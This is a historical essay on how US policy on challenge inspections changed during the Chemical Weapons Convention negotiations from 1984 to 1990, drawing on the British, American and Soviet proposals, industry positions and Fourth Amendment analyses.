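# The American retreat from anytime-anywhere inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations

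## What a challenge inspection is and why a chemical weapons ban needed one

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check that members comply. They routinely inspect the weapons stores, destruction plants and chemical factories that members have declared. Any member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection of the suspected site, whether or not it has been declared.

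Governments argued for years over how far the right to a challenge inspection should reach. In 1984 the United States proposed that members open sites to foreign inspectors at short notice, with no right to refuse. In 1991 it backed a procedure that gave the inspected state far more protection. Kenyon recalls in the 2000 survey *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that some people at the time saw this as a retreat. The treaty's terms fell between the two positions. The United States and China would face a similar choice if they ever agreed to inspect each other's AI facilities.

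### Why chemical weapons are hard to verify

Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, causing about 1.3 million casualties, 100,000 of them fatal, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a United Nations research institute's guide to the negotiations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons in war but not their production or storage. Some forty states joined with reservations, many of which kept the right to retaliate in kind. A treaty that also banned possession would need verification, a way for each member to check whether the others were complying.

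A nuclear weapons programme needs a large, specialised and costly industry, but a chemical weapons programme can use ordinary commercial equipment, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper for the US Congress. Nearly all the ingredients have civilian uses, in pesticides, medicines, plastics and paints. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be turned into mustard gas, which damages the skin, eyes and lungs, in one reaction step. Many chemical plants can switch from one product to another. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's capacity.

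One way around the difficulty would have been to take the most suspicious ingredients off the market, as the Soviet Union and its allies proposed in the mid-1980s for a family of phosphorus compounds used to make nerve agents. Bernauer reports that Western governments refused because they thought this would interfere too much with peaceful production. The ingredients would therefore stay on the market, and someone would have to check how factories used them.

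Finished weapons are not much easier to recognise. Inspectors need special instruments to tell whether a shell or bomb holds a chemical agent without opening it. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990), an article by a technical adviser to the British delegation, mentions X-rays, ultrasound and neutron activation analysis, which identifies the elements inside an object from the radiation they give off after being exposed to neutrons. Binary weapons complicate the task further because they carry two less toxic chemicals in separate containers, and the poison forms only when these mix on the way to the target.

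Satellites were of limited help because a plant that makes nerve agent looks much like any other chemical plant. Western and non-aligned governments also objected to relying on them because only the two superpowers had adequate satellite surveillance, and they might not share what they learned for fear of exposing their sources.

The earlier Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has little verification and no system of inspections. Britain and the United States had argued that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be of much military use, so a country that secretly broke a ban would gain little. They did not think this of chemical weapons, which armies had used repeatedly. Bernauer is somewhat skeptical of this argument, because military establishments that valued their chemical weapons were reluctant to give them up anyway. Kenyon describes the belief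 that a biological ban could do without elaborate verification as "since discarded".

The Soviet Union and its allies nevertheless wanted to use the biological treaty as the model. Their 1972 draft of a chemical ban followed that treaty's text and offered only consultations among the parties and, as a last resort, an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Most Western countries found this unacceptable.

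### Declared sites and suspected sites

By the mid-1980s the British government was describing verification as a system with two levels, as in a minister's answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Inspectors would routinely visit certain declared sites to check that stocks and weapons plants were being destroyed and that civilian industry was not making weapons. A stringent challenge system would deter cheating at other sites.

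Routine inspection is not enough because it covers only the plants a state declares. Suppose that a state declares forty chemical plants and makes nerve agent in an undeclared forty-first, which it runs as a paint factory. Inspectors visit all forty, take samples, check the production records and correctly report that everything is in order. Doubling the number of visits would not help, because none would be to the paint factory. If a neighbouring state learned from a defector what the factory really made, under routine inspection alone it could only complain and ask for an explanation, but a right of challenge would let it name the factory and have inspectors sent there.

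Even a declared plant could fall outside international monitoring, because the draft rules of the late 1980s contained production thresholds.

Unlike a routine visit, a challenge inspection implies an accusation, or at least a suspicion, which is one reason not to rely on challenges alone. Bernauer reports that Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China were reluctant to support challenge inspections partly because of this implication. Another British minister, in Hansard (1987), called challenge inspection "the verification of last resort".

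A challenge also depends on somebody suspecting a violation. Some Western delegations in Geneva doubted that the system would work even with challenge inspections, since inspectors might find no proof, or nothing might ever prompt a request. There was no agreement either on how small a violation the system had to catch. A quantity of nerve agent that hardly matters to a large country may be a serious threat to a small neighbor.

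### Four questions in one phrase

Western governments came to call for inspection "anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal". The phrase combines issues that a treaty has to settle separately, and a government can be generous on one and strict on another.

A hidden chemical weapons plant could be in a private factory, on an army base or in a government laboratory. If the treaty exempts any of these from challenge inspection, a country that wants to cheat can build there, out of inspectors' reach.

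Shortening the notice before an inspection gives a guilty government less time to move munitions or clean equipment, but it also gives an honest one less time to lock away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A treaty that provides for inspections on request has to settle whether the state receiving the request may refuse. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union told the Geneva negotiators that they agreed on the possibility of such inspections. The socialist countries took this to mean that the state could refuse. A treaty could also take a position between free refusal and no right to refuse. It might allow refusal only if the state offers some other proof of its innocence, or it might let an international committee stop a request before any inspection begins.

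The phrase "anytime, anywhere" does not cover what inspectors may see once they are inside a site. A state could admit a team to any site on its territory within two days and still keep it out of every building that mattered. The treaty must therefore settle whether inspectors may enter rooms, open containers, take samples and read records. Negotiators later developed rules for this, called managed access, which let the inspected state limit what inspectors see but require it to show its compliance in some other way.

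The rules on notice, access and refusal affect one another. Full access can be worthless if long notice gives a government time to remove the evidence. A government that has promised never to refuse an inspection can restrict inspectors' access and so recover much of what it gave up, without formally withdrawing the promise.

### The reciprocity problem

A state that demands the right to inspect others must grant them the same right over its own sites. This reciprocity problem applies to each of the four questions. Wider coverage, shorter notice, a stricter duty to accept inspections and fuller access all make it easier to catch another state cheating, but they expose the proposing state's own installations to the same degree.

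Some treaties avoid this by treating their members differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguishes states with nuclear weapons from states without them, and the United States did not have to accept inspection of its civilian nuclear plants, though it volunteered some. Under the chemical treaty, as the Office of Technology Assessment explains, every member has the same reporting and inspection duties, whether or not it has chemical weapons.

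According to Cooper, a request could name a chemical plant, but also an ammunition depot, a factory that assembles nuclear missiles, a communications facility or a military command complex. The existence of some sites may be secret, but a government could not plausibly answer a request by denying that the site existed. The burden is heaviest for a state with many military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, because it may reveal important ones to foreign inspectors even if it is in full compliance.

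Accounts differ on which secrets mattered most in Geneva. Bernauer, who finished the guide in December 1989, identifies two main worries about intrusive inspection. Some non-aligned countries and China feared that others would misuse requests to embarrass them or gather intelligence, while Western countries were mostly concerned about their chemical companies' trade secrets. Bernauer mentions military information only in a footnote. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that, although American negotiators often spoke about industry, protecting national security information had been a much greater problem, above all in challenge inspections of military and intelligence sites. The accounts may differ partly because they were written at different times. Delegations may also have found it easier to talk in public about company secrets than about their own secret bases.

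Kenyon recalls that Western governments at first maintained that reciprocal, intrusive verification was no problem for "open" democratic societies, and challenged the "closed" socialist states to open up. The socialist states replied that the West simply wanted a way to spy.

### The British paper of February 1984

These arguments took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva with 40 member states, including the five recognised nuclear powers. Most members belonged to a Western, a socialist or a neutral and non-aligned group, but China belonged to none of them. The Conference took decisions by consensus, so one delegation could hold up a clause that all the others wanted. From 1984 its committee on chemical weapons revised a common draft of the treaty, called the rolling text, each year. Negotiators could put disputed wording in square brackets and record objections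 and reservations in footnotes.

Britain made its case for challenge inspection to the Conference before the United States submitted a draft treaty. The United Kingdom's working paper *Verification and Compliance* (1984), CD/431, is dated 10 February. A Foreign Office minister presented the proposals in Geneva on 14 February, according to Hansard (1984).

In the paper, Britain argued that routine inspections would cover only declared sites, so suspicions could still arise about other places. It wanted a separate procedure that applied "irrespective of whether or not a site was declared". This would deter evasion, give early warning of a breach, and restore confidence where a suspicion proved unfounded. Britain meant it to supplement routine inspection, which could provide a good deal of assurance without political controversy.

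The proposal's notice rules were fairly relaxed. A state with a suspicion would submit its information to a committee of the treaty's members, which would ask the suspected state for an explanation. If no acceptable answer came within seven days of the request, a smaller council or fact-finding panel would have another seven days to start the inspection process. A suspected state might therefore have up to two weeks' warning, although the committee could shorten both periods. The request also needed reasonable grounds, but Britain thought it premature to define adequate information in advance.

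The United Kingdom wanted every member to be under a "stringent obligation" to accept a challenge inspection, but conceded that a state might be unwilling to agree to this unless it could refuse in exceptional circumstances. It therefore proposed to allow refusal but attach consequences. The refusing state would have seven days to propose other on-site measures that could settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt. If it offered nothing acceptable, the accuser could present more evidence and ask again. After a second refusal, the case would go to the full committee and then, if necessary, to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could withdraw from the treaty. In certain circumstances, a refusal would count as prima facie evidence of a breach.

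Britain did not say whose reluctance it had in mind. The wording could apply to the Soviet Union or to any other government with sites it would rather not show, including Britain, which had several. The paper has almost nothing on what inspectors might see inside the inspection area, and it leaves even the definition of that area for later work.

In March a British minister told the House of Commons that the proposal had received strong international support and that he hoped the American draft would follow soon (Hansard, *Chemical Weapons*). The American draft arrived in April with much stricter terms.

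## The American "open invitation" proposal of 1984

On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a complete draft treaty, CD/500, to the Conference on Disarmament. It would have banned the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons. President Ronald Reagan had approved the initiative about two weeks earlier in a secret directive, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984).

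Bush told the delegates that the draft included ideas from other governments and closely followed an outline that Washington had given the Conference in February 1983. The new part was an inspection procedure that the Americans called an "open invitation".

### Bush's speech in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) contains the whole speech. Bush argued that the earlier agreements on chemical and biological weapons had no effective verification or enforcement, and cited reports of violations over the previous three years in South-East Asia, Afghanistan and the Middle East.

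He then listed four things that a state would have to know about the others before it could sign a ban: that they had destroyed all their stocks, that they had destroyed all their declared production plants, that they had no undeclared stocks, and that they had no undeclared plants.

For the first two, inspectors would at least know where to go. The Soviet Union had recently said it would consider letting international inspectors stay continuously at the sites where it destroyed its declared stocks. Bush welcomed this and proposed similar monitoring for production plants, along with periodic inspections.

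The other two concerned undeclared sites, which Bush called "our most formidable challenge". He said that governments could meet it only by accepting a new degree of openness. The United States was therefore willing to open all its "military or government-owned or government-controlled facilities" to international inspection at short notice if the other parties did the same.

The proposal was meant to deter governments from cheating through the risk that inspectors would arrive at short notice and collect the evidence for an international response. Bush did not promise that they would find every hidden shell.

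Bush also conceded that the procedure would burden the United States. All governments have secrets, he said, but some spoke as if openness harmed only them. He said openness of this kind "would come at a price", which the United States was willing to accept. He did not say what that might involve, or which American programmes foreign inspectors might see. Near the end he said the offer went far beyond what the United States would have done a few years earlier. He did not insist that the final treaty match the draft exactly.

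### The two inspection articles

The draft gave a state with doubts about another several options, the mildest being consultation. The other state had to supply enough information to clear up those doubts, and any two states could arrange inspections between themselves. A state still not satisfied could ask for a special session of all the members. Bernauer notes that the negotiators later took over most of these provisions almost unchanged.

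The draft had two procedures for inspections on request. Under Article X, which covered military and government facilities, a state could not refuse an inspection. Article XI covered every kind of facility, but the state receiving the request could refuse it.

Under Article X, as Bernauer describes it, if one member suspected another of hiding nerve gas shells at an army depot, for example, its inspection request would go to a five-member Fact-Finding Panel: the United States, the Soviet Union, one other Western state, one other socialist state, and one neutral or non-aligned state. Only this panel could start the inspection, and the suspected state would then have 48 hours' notice and no right to refuse. In *A Chemical Weapons Treaty*, an article for American soldiers, Colonel James Covington (1991) summarises the draft as providing "unimpeded access" to any place that the state's government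 controlled.

Accounts of the time limit differ. Bernauer gives 48 hours, but *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet pamphlet on the Marxists Internet Archive, says inspectors would enter within 24. Both limits are far shorter than the roughly two weeks a suspected state might have had under the British paper of February.

The panel was meant to stop abusive requests before any inspectors set out. Most delegations, including Western ones, disliked the idea. They argued that every member should have the right to start an inspection, and that the panel would decide on political grounds. Because the panel had two Western and two socialist seats, its neutral or non-aligned member would often have the deciding vote, which put a heavy burden on that country. In September 1989 the head of the American delegation said that his government still formally supported the panel but admitted that few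 others did.

The filter also limited the promise of inspection without refusal. The suspected state could not turn inspectors away, but it might escape inspection if its friends on the panel, or a nervous non-aligned member, voted against the request. This mattered most for the two superpowers, because each had a permanent seat.

If the same shells were in a private warehouse, the accuser would have to use Article XI, and the government of the suspected state could refuse. The Americans had two procedures because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Washington considered it reasonable to agree in advance to searches of its own bases and offices, but a private owner had the right to refuse a search made without good cause, and Article XI took account of this.

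The right to refuse an inspection was meant to protect private owners, but it belonged to the state, and any government could have used it, whatever its own constitution said about searches. If a private company had owned the undeclared nerve agent plant disguised as a paint factory in the earlier example, its government could lawfully have kept the inspectors out. The draft was therefore strictest about government sites and fairly lenient about private ones, where a cheating state might well choose to hide its production.

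### State-owned industry and private firms

The Soviet ambassador, Viktor Issraelyan, spoke right after Bush. He said almost nothing about the draft, except that his delegation would study it as it studied every document. Most of his speech was about nuclear weapons and the loss of trust between the superpowers. He denied that the Soviet Union opposed verification and listed the methods it proposed for a chemical treaty. These included each country's own monitoring, permanent international inspection of some sites, and challenge inspections.

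Moscow and Washington, however, meant different things by a challenge inspection. The socialist countries still held that the state receiving a request must make the final decision. A Soviet working paper, *Proposal concerning the content of the provision of the future convention* (1984), dealt with how a state should consider a request for an inspection on its territory, which suggests that the state could refuse.

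The Soviet response soon became openly hostile. *USSR and negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a catalogue by the document archive CBW Events, lists a Reuters report of 27 April headlined "Moscow says US draft a set back".

The pamphlet sets out the main objection, which concerned ownership. The procedure that allowed no refusal applied to facilities that a government owned or controlled. This covered practically all Soviet industry, but most American companies were private. If the two countries had identical pesticide plants, the Soviet plant would have to admit inspectors under Article X, while the American government could refuse them entry to the other under Article XI.

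American journalists noticed the difference at once. According to the pamphlet, a reporter at a press conference in Washington on 19 April asked a State Department spokesman whether the rule would cover every facility in the Soviet Union but leave out the plants of a private American chemical company, and whether this was unequal. The spokesman had no coherent answer. The Soviet government added that some non-aligned and Western countries would have the same problem because they had nationalised part of their industry.

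The Soviet Union had a related complaint about the most poisonous chemicals. It wanted each country to make them at a single specialised plant under strict control, while the United States wanted private companies to remain free to make them for medicine, research, farming and other peaceful purposes. In Moscow's view, Washington was asking for leniency at the plants that could most easily make nerve agents.

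The objection was correct about Article X, but the Soviet government exaggerated when it claimed that the draft would exempt private firms from control. In the same pamphlet, it complained that inspectors would regularly visit chemical plants, including those that worked only for peaceful purposes. Private American plants would thus have had routine inspections, and other states could still have requested a challenge inspection under Article XI. The gap was that such a request could be refused, which mattered most at undeclared sites.

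The United States partly gave way in April 1986, amending Article X to cover any facility, private or public, that provided goods or services to the government. Bernauer explains the change as an attempt not to discriminate against countries with little or no private chemical industry. A company that sold protective masks to the American army would now fall under the stricter procedure, but a plant with only commercial customers would not.

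The Soviet Union still wanted the procedure to cover all private installations, including those that American multinationals owned in other countries. It was making the same argument in 1989, two years after it accepted mandatory challenge inspections.

A wider American offer probably would not have satisfied Moscow in 1984. The Soviet government complained both that private firms were left out and that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. Washington could have answered the first complaint only by opening more sites, which would have made the second one worse.

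### American sincerity

Some critics questioned American motives before the draft was public. Bush told the Conference that he was "saddened and disappointed" by statements that attributed the initiative to politics, and that he hoped the negotiations would prove American sincerity. Issraelyan did not directly accuse him of bad faith, but said that his government opposed talk of dialogue "for the purposes of propaganda and internal policy" and that the Soviet side, for its part, did not use verification to block negotiations. He complained that the United States and Britain kept discussing verification of a nuclear test ban while refusing to negotiate a treaty.

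In the pamphlet, the Soviet government openly accused Washington of offering terms that other states were bound to reject, so that it could then tell Congress that no treaty was possible and that the country had to rearm. According to the pamphlet, Reagan needed to look willing to negotiate because he faced an election in November and talks on nuclear weapons had broken down, while the Pentagon wanted money from Congress for new chemical weapons, including binary ones.

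The pamphlet cites Bush's own speech as confirmation. Bush did say that the United States was preparing for the possibility of producing modern chemical weapons if there was no comprehensive ban, but he also said that his government would do all it could to achieve a treaty that made new production unnecessary. His remark about production shows that the administration had a fallback. It does not show that the administration wanted the talks to fail. The pamphlet offers no evidence from inside the American government, and its publishers had an obvious interest in blaming Washington for the lack of progress.

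In the same year, the Conference based the structure of the rolling text on the draft and included many of its provisions, so the draft did not wreck the negotiations.

Reagan's directive is better evidence of American thinking because he did not write it to persuade the Soviet Union or the public. It supports part of the Soviet case, that the treaty proposal and the weapons programme belonged to one policy. Reagan told officials to develop a strategy that made clear how important modernising American chemical weapons was to both deterrence and the negotiations, and to keep the programme going until an effective ban was in place.

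The rest of the White House directive suggests that the proposal was more than propaganda. Reagan argued, as Bush later did in public, that the inspections would raise the risk of detection and provide evidence of violations. He thought agreement on inspections could be a major step in arms control. He also wanted informal talks with the Soviet Union, alongside those in Geneva, on special arrangements that would make Soviet compliance more likely. Before the United States signed anything, the two countries would have to agree that their declarations of stocks and plants were accurate and complete. This condition was demanding, but there would have been little reason to state it if nobody in Washington took the prospect of a treaty seriously.

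Reagan also ordered officials to examine security measures that could reduce the risk to American secrets at sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons if inspectors came at short notice. The administration would have had less reason to do this if it had been certain that the Soviets would refuse the proposal.

None of this settles what Reagan's advisers privately expected. The directive records what the president ordered, and officials might have prepared for inspections they thought unlikely. Expecting a refusal is also different from wanting one. The administration could have believed that Moscow would say no, hoped to gain some credit from this, and still have been ready to carry out the offer if Moscow said yes. The directive is good evidence that the United States was ready in principle to accept the inspections, but weaker evidence that anyone expected to have to do so soon.

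Reagan decided to make the offer and, in the same document, told officials to study how the country could cope with the consequences. This suggests that Bush was promising to accept inspections before his government had fully worked out what those consequences would be. Washington could put off that work as long as the Soviet Union refused.

### The original intent

Seven years later Covington gave a different account of what the United States had meant. He was the senior chemical officer on the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the American armed forces, and ran its branch for chemical weapons negotiations. He wrote that the "ominous phrase" about inspection anywhere, at any time and without refusal had become associated with the American position, but described inspections much more intrusive than the United States had originally intended. He maintained that the United States had consistently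 opposed inspections that took too little account of national security, company secrets and the law.

In *Still Rudderless*, a 1999 essay on the treaty's first two years, Amy Smithson interprets the same draft as a proposal for inspection at any time and any place, with no right of refusal. She calls the idea "nothing short of revolutionary" and says it shocked other governments because states had until then monitored arms control agreements only with satellites and other intelligence, and the superpowers had not yet conducted even routine inspections of each other's sites.

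Smithson somewhat overstates the proposal's novelty. Bernauer points out that the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, already provided for special inspections. But it would have been a very large change for the United States and the Soviet Union to open their military bases to inspectors at a day or two's notice.

Both writers had a reason to read the draft as they did. Covington was explaining a new American plan that gave the inspected state far more protection, and it helped his case if the plan seemed to continue old policy. Smithson was criticising the United States for undermining the treaty's inspections in the late 1990s, and a bold proposal in 1984 made the later conduct look worse.

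The draft's terms support Smithson's account of when inspections could take place and whether a state could refuse them, at least for sites under Article X. She overstates where inspectors could go, because a state could refuse an inspection of a purely private site. Covington rightly notes that the draft referred to places under government control. Bernauer also reports continuing doubts about the word "anywhere".

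Covington's larger claim, about intent, is hard to reconcile with the directive. In it, Reagan approved an "anywhere-anytime" system of challenge inspections for military sites and others that the government owned or controlled. The phrase was in the directive itself and was not just a label that critics or foreign diplomats attached later. The limit on the proposal's scope exempted private property, but it did little to protect the secrets that Covington, as an officer, had most reason to worry about. Army bases, weapons laboratories and intelligence facilities were all subject to inspection without refusal.

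Covington is more convincing about the wish to protect secrets, which existed from the start. But Reagan's order did not specify how to protect them. Guards could cover equipment and lock away documents before the inspectors arrived, and still let them go wherever they liked. Keeping inspectors out of certain buildings would have conflicted with the draft, which by Covington's own account promised them unimpeded access.

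## Soviet acceptance and American second thoughts, 1987–1990

The Soviet Union rejected mandatory challenge inspections in 1984 but accepted them in August 1987. American officials then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors arriving at their own bases, laboratories and factories. Over the next three years the United States became less willing to let them in.

### How Moscow came round

In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), who both worked for the Soviet foreign ministry, trace Soviet policy on inspections back to the 1920s. They point out that in March 1928 their government proposed an arms reduction treaty with international on-site inspections wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of a breach. Most Western states rejected the proposal the following year. The State Department had already told American delegates that the United States would not tolerate inspection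 by foreign bodies.

After the Second World War the two countries reversed their positions on inspection. The United States had many more nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would collect intelligence on their forces while nobody disarmed. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" plan because the Americans could have used what they learned to aim their nuclear weapons more accurately. Kokeyev and Androsov admit that this distrust became a "stable bias against on-site inspection", which lasted until shortly before they wrote. As serving diplomats, they put much of the blame on Western governments for pressing the point too hard. But American officials later worried in much the same way that an inspector looking for one weapon at an American site would learn about others.

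Soviet policy changed quickly after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In January 1986, as Bernauer recounts, Gorbachev offered to declare the country's chemical weapons plants once a treaty took effect. In February 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to say where it kept its stocks and to let inspectors see them. It also accepted mandatory challenge inspections after a report that someone had used chemical weapons and at sites that a state had already declared. In March it acknowledged for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April Gorbachev said it had stopped making them.

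The February offer still left out undeclared sites, which were the main reason for having challenge inspections. Britain had suggested a way round this in 1986, under which the inspected state could, in exceptional cases, propose an alternative to full access, such as letting inspectors watch a building from outside or take samples around it. Bernauer thinks the proposal prepared the way for the Soviet change of position. The United States did not support it. Earlier in 1987 its delegation had doubted that such alternatives were much use, and held that if the two states could not agree on one, the inspection should go ahead with full access.

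### The speech of 6 August 1987

The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, addressed the Conference on Disarmament on 6 August 1987, according to the French edition of its official record, *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987). He spent about a third of his speech on nuclear missiles, particularly 72 American warheads for Pershing missiles in West Germany, then discussed verification, nuclear testing and weapons in space before turning to chemical weapons.

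Shevardnadze said he had instructions to announce that the Soviet delegation would now work on the basis that the treaty must make challenge inspections mandatory and legally binding, "sans droit de refus" (without right of refusal). He offered the decision as proof that his government was committed to real verification. He did not say how much notice a state should get or what inspectors could see once inside.

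The Soviet delegation gave some of the missing details at the Conference's next plenary meeting. Bernauer reports that, with some reservations, it accepted the terms of the American draft, including the 48-hour limit, without the alternatives to full access that Britain had suggested. It also proposed that a state that abused the procedure should compensate the victim, but it did not define abuse or say what form the compensation would take.

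Soviet leaders may have welcomed the chance to embarrass the Americans by accepting their proposal, but they also made concessions of their own. In October 1987 about 130 representatives of 51 states, along with 50 journalists, visited the Soviet chemical weapons site at Shikhany. At the end of the year Moscow declared that its stockpile did not exceed 50,000 tons. Some Western observers thought the figure far too low and suspected that the hosts at Shikhany had not shown every type of weapon. By the end of 1989, however, the United States had reportedly reduced its own estimate to about 50,000 tons. Bernauer attributes the new Soviet position mainly to domestic political change, which explains the number of concessions better than a bluff does.

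### A demand becomes an obligation

Until August 1987 the American offer had carried little risk for Washington, because no treaty could take effect while the Soviet Union refused its central inspection clause. The risk became real when Shevardnadze accepted the clause in a speech that month. In the same speech, he said of missile inspections that there could be no full trust without complete reciprocity. Argentina's ambassador, who spoke after him, praised the chemical treaty because it would have only one class of member, with the same verification for all, which meant the United States would have no special status.

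If the treaty had come into force on the terms discussed in Geneva at the end of the 1980s, the Soviet Union could have requested an inspection of a Nevada hangar that held a secret aircraft, even if there had never been chemical weapons anywhere near it. Inspectors could have watched the exits and searched vehicles going in and out. None of them could have been a Soviet citizen, but the draft rules also required the host to admit an observer from the requesting state, so a Soviet official might have accompanied the team to the hangar door.

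The public American position did not change for some time. The State Department's *Fact Sheet*, a briefing paper from late 1988, describes the 1984 draft as still the basis for negotiations. It credits the Soviet Union with a more constructive attitude and notes that Moscow was pressing for an early treaty. The department expected to keep working with Britain on the remaining problems but saw no immediate solutions.

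The two superpowers also worked on the details in private talks, and by September 1989 they had agreed on procedures for challenge inspections, drawing on their experience with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The American ambassador in Geneva called the two countries' positions "identical".

### Military and intelligence secrets

Others were less sure that the United States could accept the position its ambassador described. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, identifies the protection of national security secrets as the main reason people in the US administration were coming to favour a limited right of refusal. Greco was an outside observer at a research institute in Rome, but the Office of Technology Assessment, which worked for Congress, came to the same view two years later, and so did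 Covington, who had handled the issue for the Joint Staff.

None of them names a particular secret programme that inspectors would have endangered. The best evidence of how strongly Washington felt comes from other treaties. Greco reports that in the missile talks the United States refused intrusive inspection of missile factories to protect national security. The resulting treaty allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of such plants but did not provide for challenge inspections at undeclared sites. Bernauer remarks that short-notice inspections under that treaty had become almost routine by 1989. This gave American officials some reassurance about inspections at listed missile bases, but little idea of what might happen at a site they had never declared.

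In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, by contrast, the United States supported monitoring of weapons factories, and Britain and France opposed it. The treaty covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals, so inspectors would have visited British and French factories but none in the United States. The final text let a state refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no forbidden equipment, and let it keep inspectors away from "sensitive points" elsewhere.

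Intelligence services were also wary of inspections that their own governments might request, because a government might have to justify its request by explaining what its satellites or agents had found, and so reveal how they had found it. Bernauer reports this worry among the delegations with the most advanced surveillance but does not think it very serious. The draft required the requesting state only to name the site and describe the suspected violation.

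There is less direct evidence about nuclear weapons plants. Cooper listed a nuclear missile assembly plant among the places a request might name, but this was a British adviser's example, not an American complaint. The concern is still easy to understand, because someone searching a weapons plant for nerve agent might learn about warhead design or production rates. The US government owned its nuclear weapons plants and hired contractors to run them, and the treaty gave it no reason to expect that they would be exempt.

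Defence contractors were private companies with their own trade secrets, but they also held secrets belonging to the armed forces. Since the American amendment of 1986, the strict inspection article had covered any company that supplied the government.

Some people in Washington also doubted that taking these risks would improve security much. Bernauer gives the example of a panel led by Fred Iklé, a former defence official, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, which reported to the secretary of defence and thought a complete chemical ban impossible to verify. If the panel was right, the United States would expose its secrets and still fail to catch a determined cheat. Supporters of inspection could reply that inspections were meant to make cheating risky, as Bush had argued in 1984, and could do so without succeeding every time.

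### What the chemical companies wanted

The chemical industry took a serious interest in the talks only when a treaty began to look likely. On 12 October 1987, two months after Shevardnadze's speech, the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association announced its support for the treaty. According to Bernauer, the association represented about 90 per cent of American chemical manufacturing.

Its support came with conditions. It urged the government to press for rules to protect confidential business information, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian production, and argued that no routine inspection system could be foolproof. These complaints were about routine inspections, and the last one, if anything, strengthened the case for challenge inspections.

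Inspections would mean paperwork and expense for companies, and an inspector who saw a new manufacturing process might let a competitor learn about it. But the industry became more cooperative as the talks went on. Its representatives met the negotiators regularly from 1987. At a conference of 66 governments in Canberra in September 1989, the world's chemical companies jointly declared for the first time that they would work for a global ban. The American association also announced a voluntary programme there, under which 175 firms would report suspicious orders to the government.

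This evidence suggests that chemical companies mainly wanted confidentiality rules and did not campaign against challenge inspection. It is limited, because a trade association's statement can hide disagreement among its members and no chemical company wanted to appear to protect poison gas. But when the association set out its objections, mandatory challenge inspection had just become a real prospect, and Bernauer does not list it among the association's complaints.

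The commercial concern can largely be separated from the military one because they call for different remedies. A government can compensate a company for the financial loss of a trade secret, and a treaty can forbid inspectors to disclose what they see. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had such rules for its inspections of civilian nuclear plants, and Greco reports few cases of alleged misconduct by its staff, none of them very significant.

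Rules of this kind give much less protection to military secrets. A company worries about a competitor who is not present, but an army may worry about the state that requested the inspection. That state would have an observer on site and would receive the inspectors' report. It could remember what it learned whatever the treaty said, and compensation would not restore the secrecy of the aircraft in Nevada.

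The two concerns overlap at defence contractors. If a company makes a coating that hides aircraft from radar, the formula is both a trade secret and a military secret. Greco adds that armed forces increasingly used the same technology as civilian industry, which made the two kinds of secret harder to separate. For an ordinary maker of paints or pesticides, though, the problem was mostly commercial, and the industry had shown it was willing to negotiate about it. The pressure to restrict challenge inspections more likely came from the people responsible for military secrets.

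### Foreign inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The constitutional objection predated both the Soviet concession and the industry's interest. American drafters had tried to address it in 1984 by allowing a state to refuse inspection of purely private sites. But Moscow wanted mandatory inspections to cover all private installations too, which would have ruled out that solution.

The fullest account is *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. It starts from the rule that no treaty may override the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment usually requires officials to get a warrant from a neutral judge before they inspect private premises, but the draft treaty did not provide for warrants.

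Stockton argues that the amendment would apply even though the inspectors would work for an international organisation and not for the American government. The United States would have agreed to the inspections and would have to help carry them out, so in law they would count as its own actions. A company could sue, and a court might rule against the treaty.

How serious the problem was depended on who owned the site. Federal sites such as army bases, intelligence stations and government-owned nuclear weapons plants posed no problem, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect the government from searches it has accepted.

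Under Stockton's proposal, a company that wants a government contract or licence could agree in advance to give up its right to object to inspections, as long as this had a reasonable connection with the government's interest. Stockton recommends that the government require such waivers from contractors and licensees whose work involves national security.

American courts already allowed officials to inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant, and declared chemical plants could come under this exception. It required a law that set out why the inspections were necessary, gave owners notice to expect them and limited what inspectors could do, so that the law partly replaced a warrant. Congress could pass such a law for plants that handled the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists. Stockton found two flaws in the draft treaty by this standard. It did not specify how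 often routine inspections would take place, so owners would not have proper notice, and it did not limit which business papers inspectors could read.

Challenge inspections were harder to fit into this scheme because they rest on suspicion of wrongdoing, which brings stronger Fourth Amendment protection. For example, an undeclared paint factory in Ohio might use no listed chemicals and have no government contracts, but another state could request an inspection because it suspects the factory of making nerve agent. If the team enters without the owner's consent or a warrant, the search may be unconstitutional. If the government seeks a warrant, a judge may find the evidence too weak and refuse. The United States would then be in breach of a treaty that allowed no refusal.

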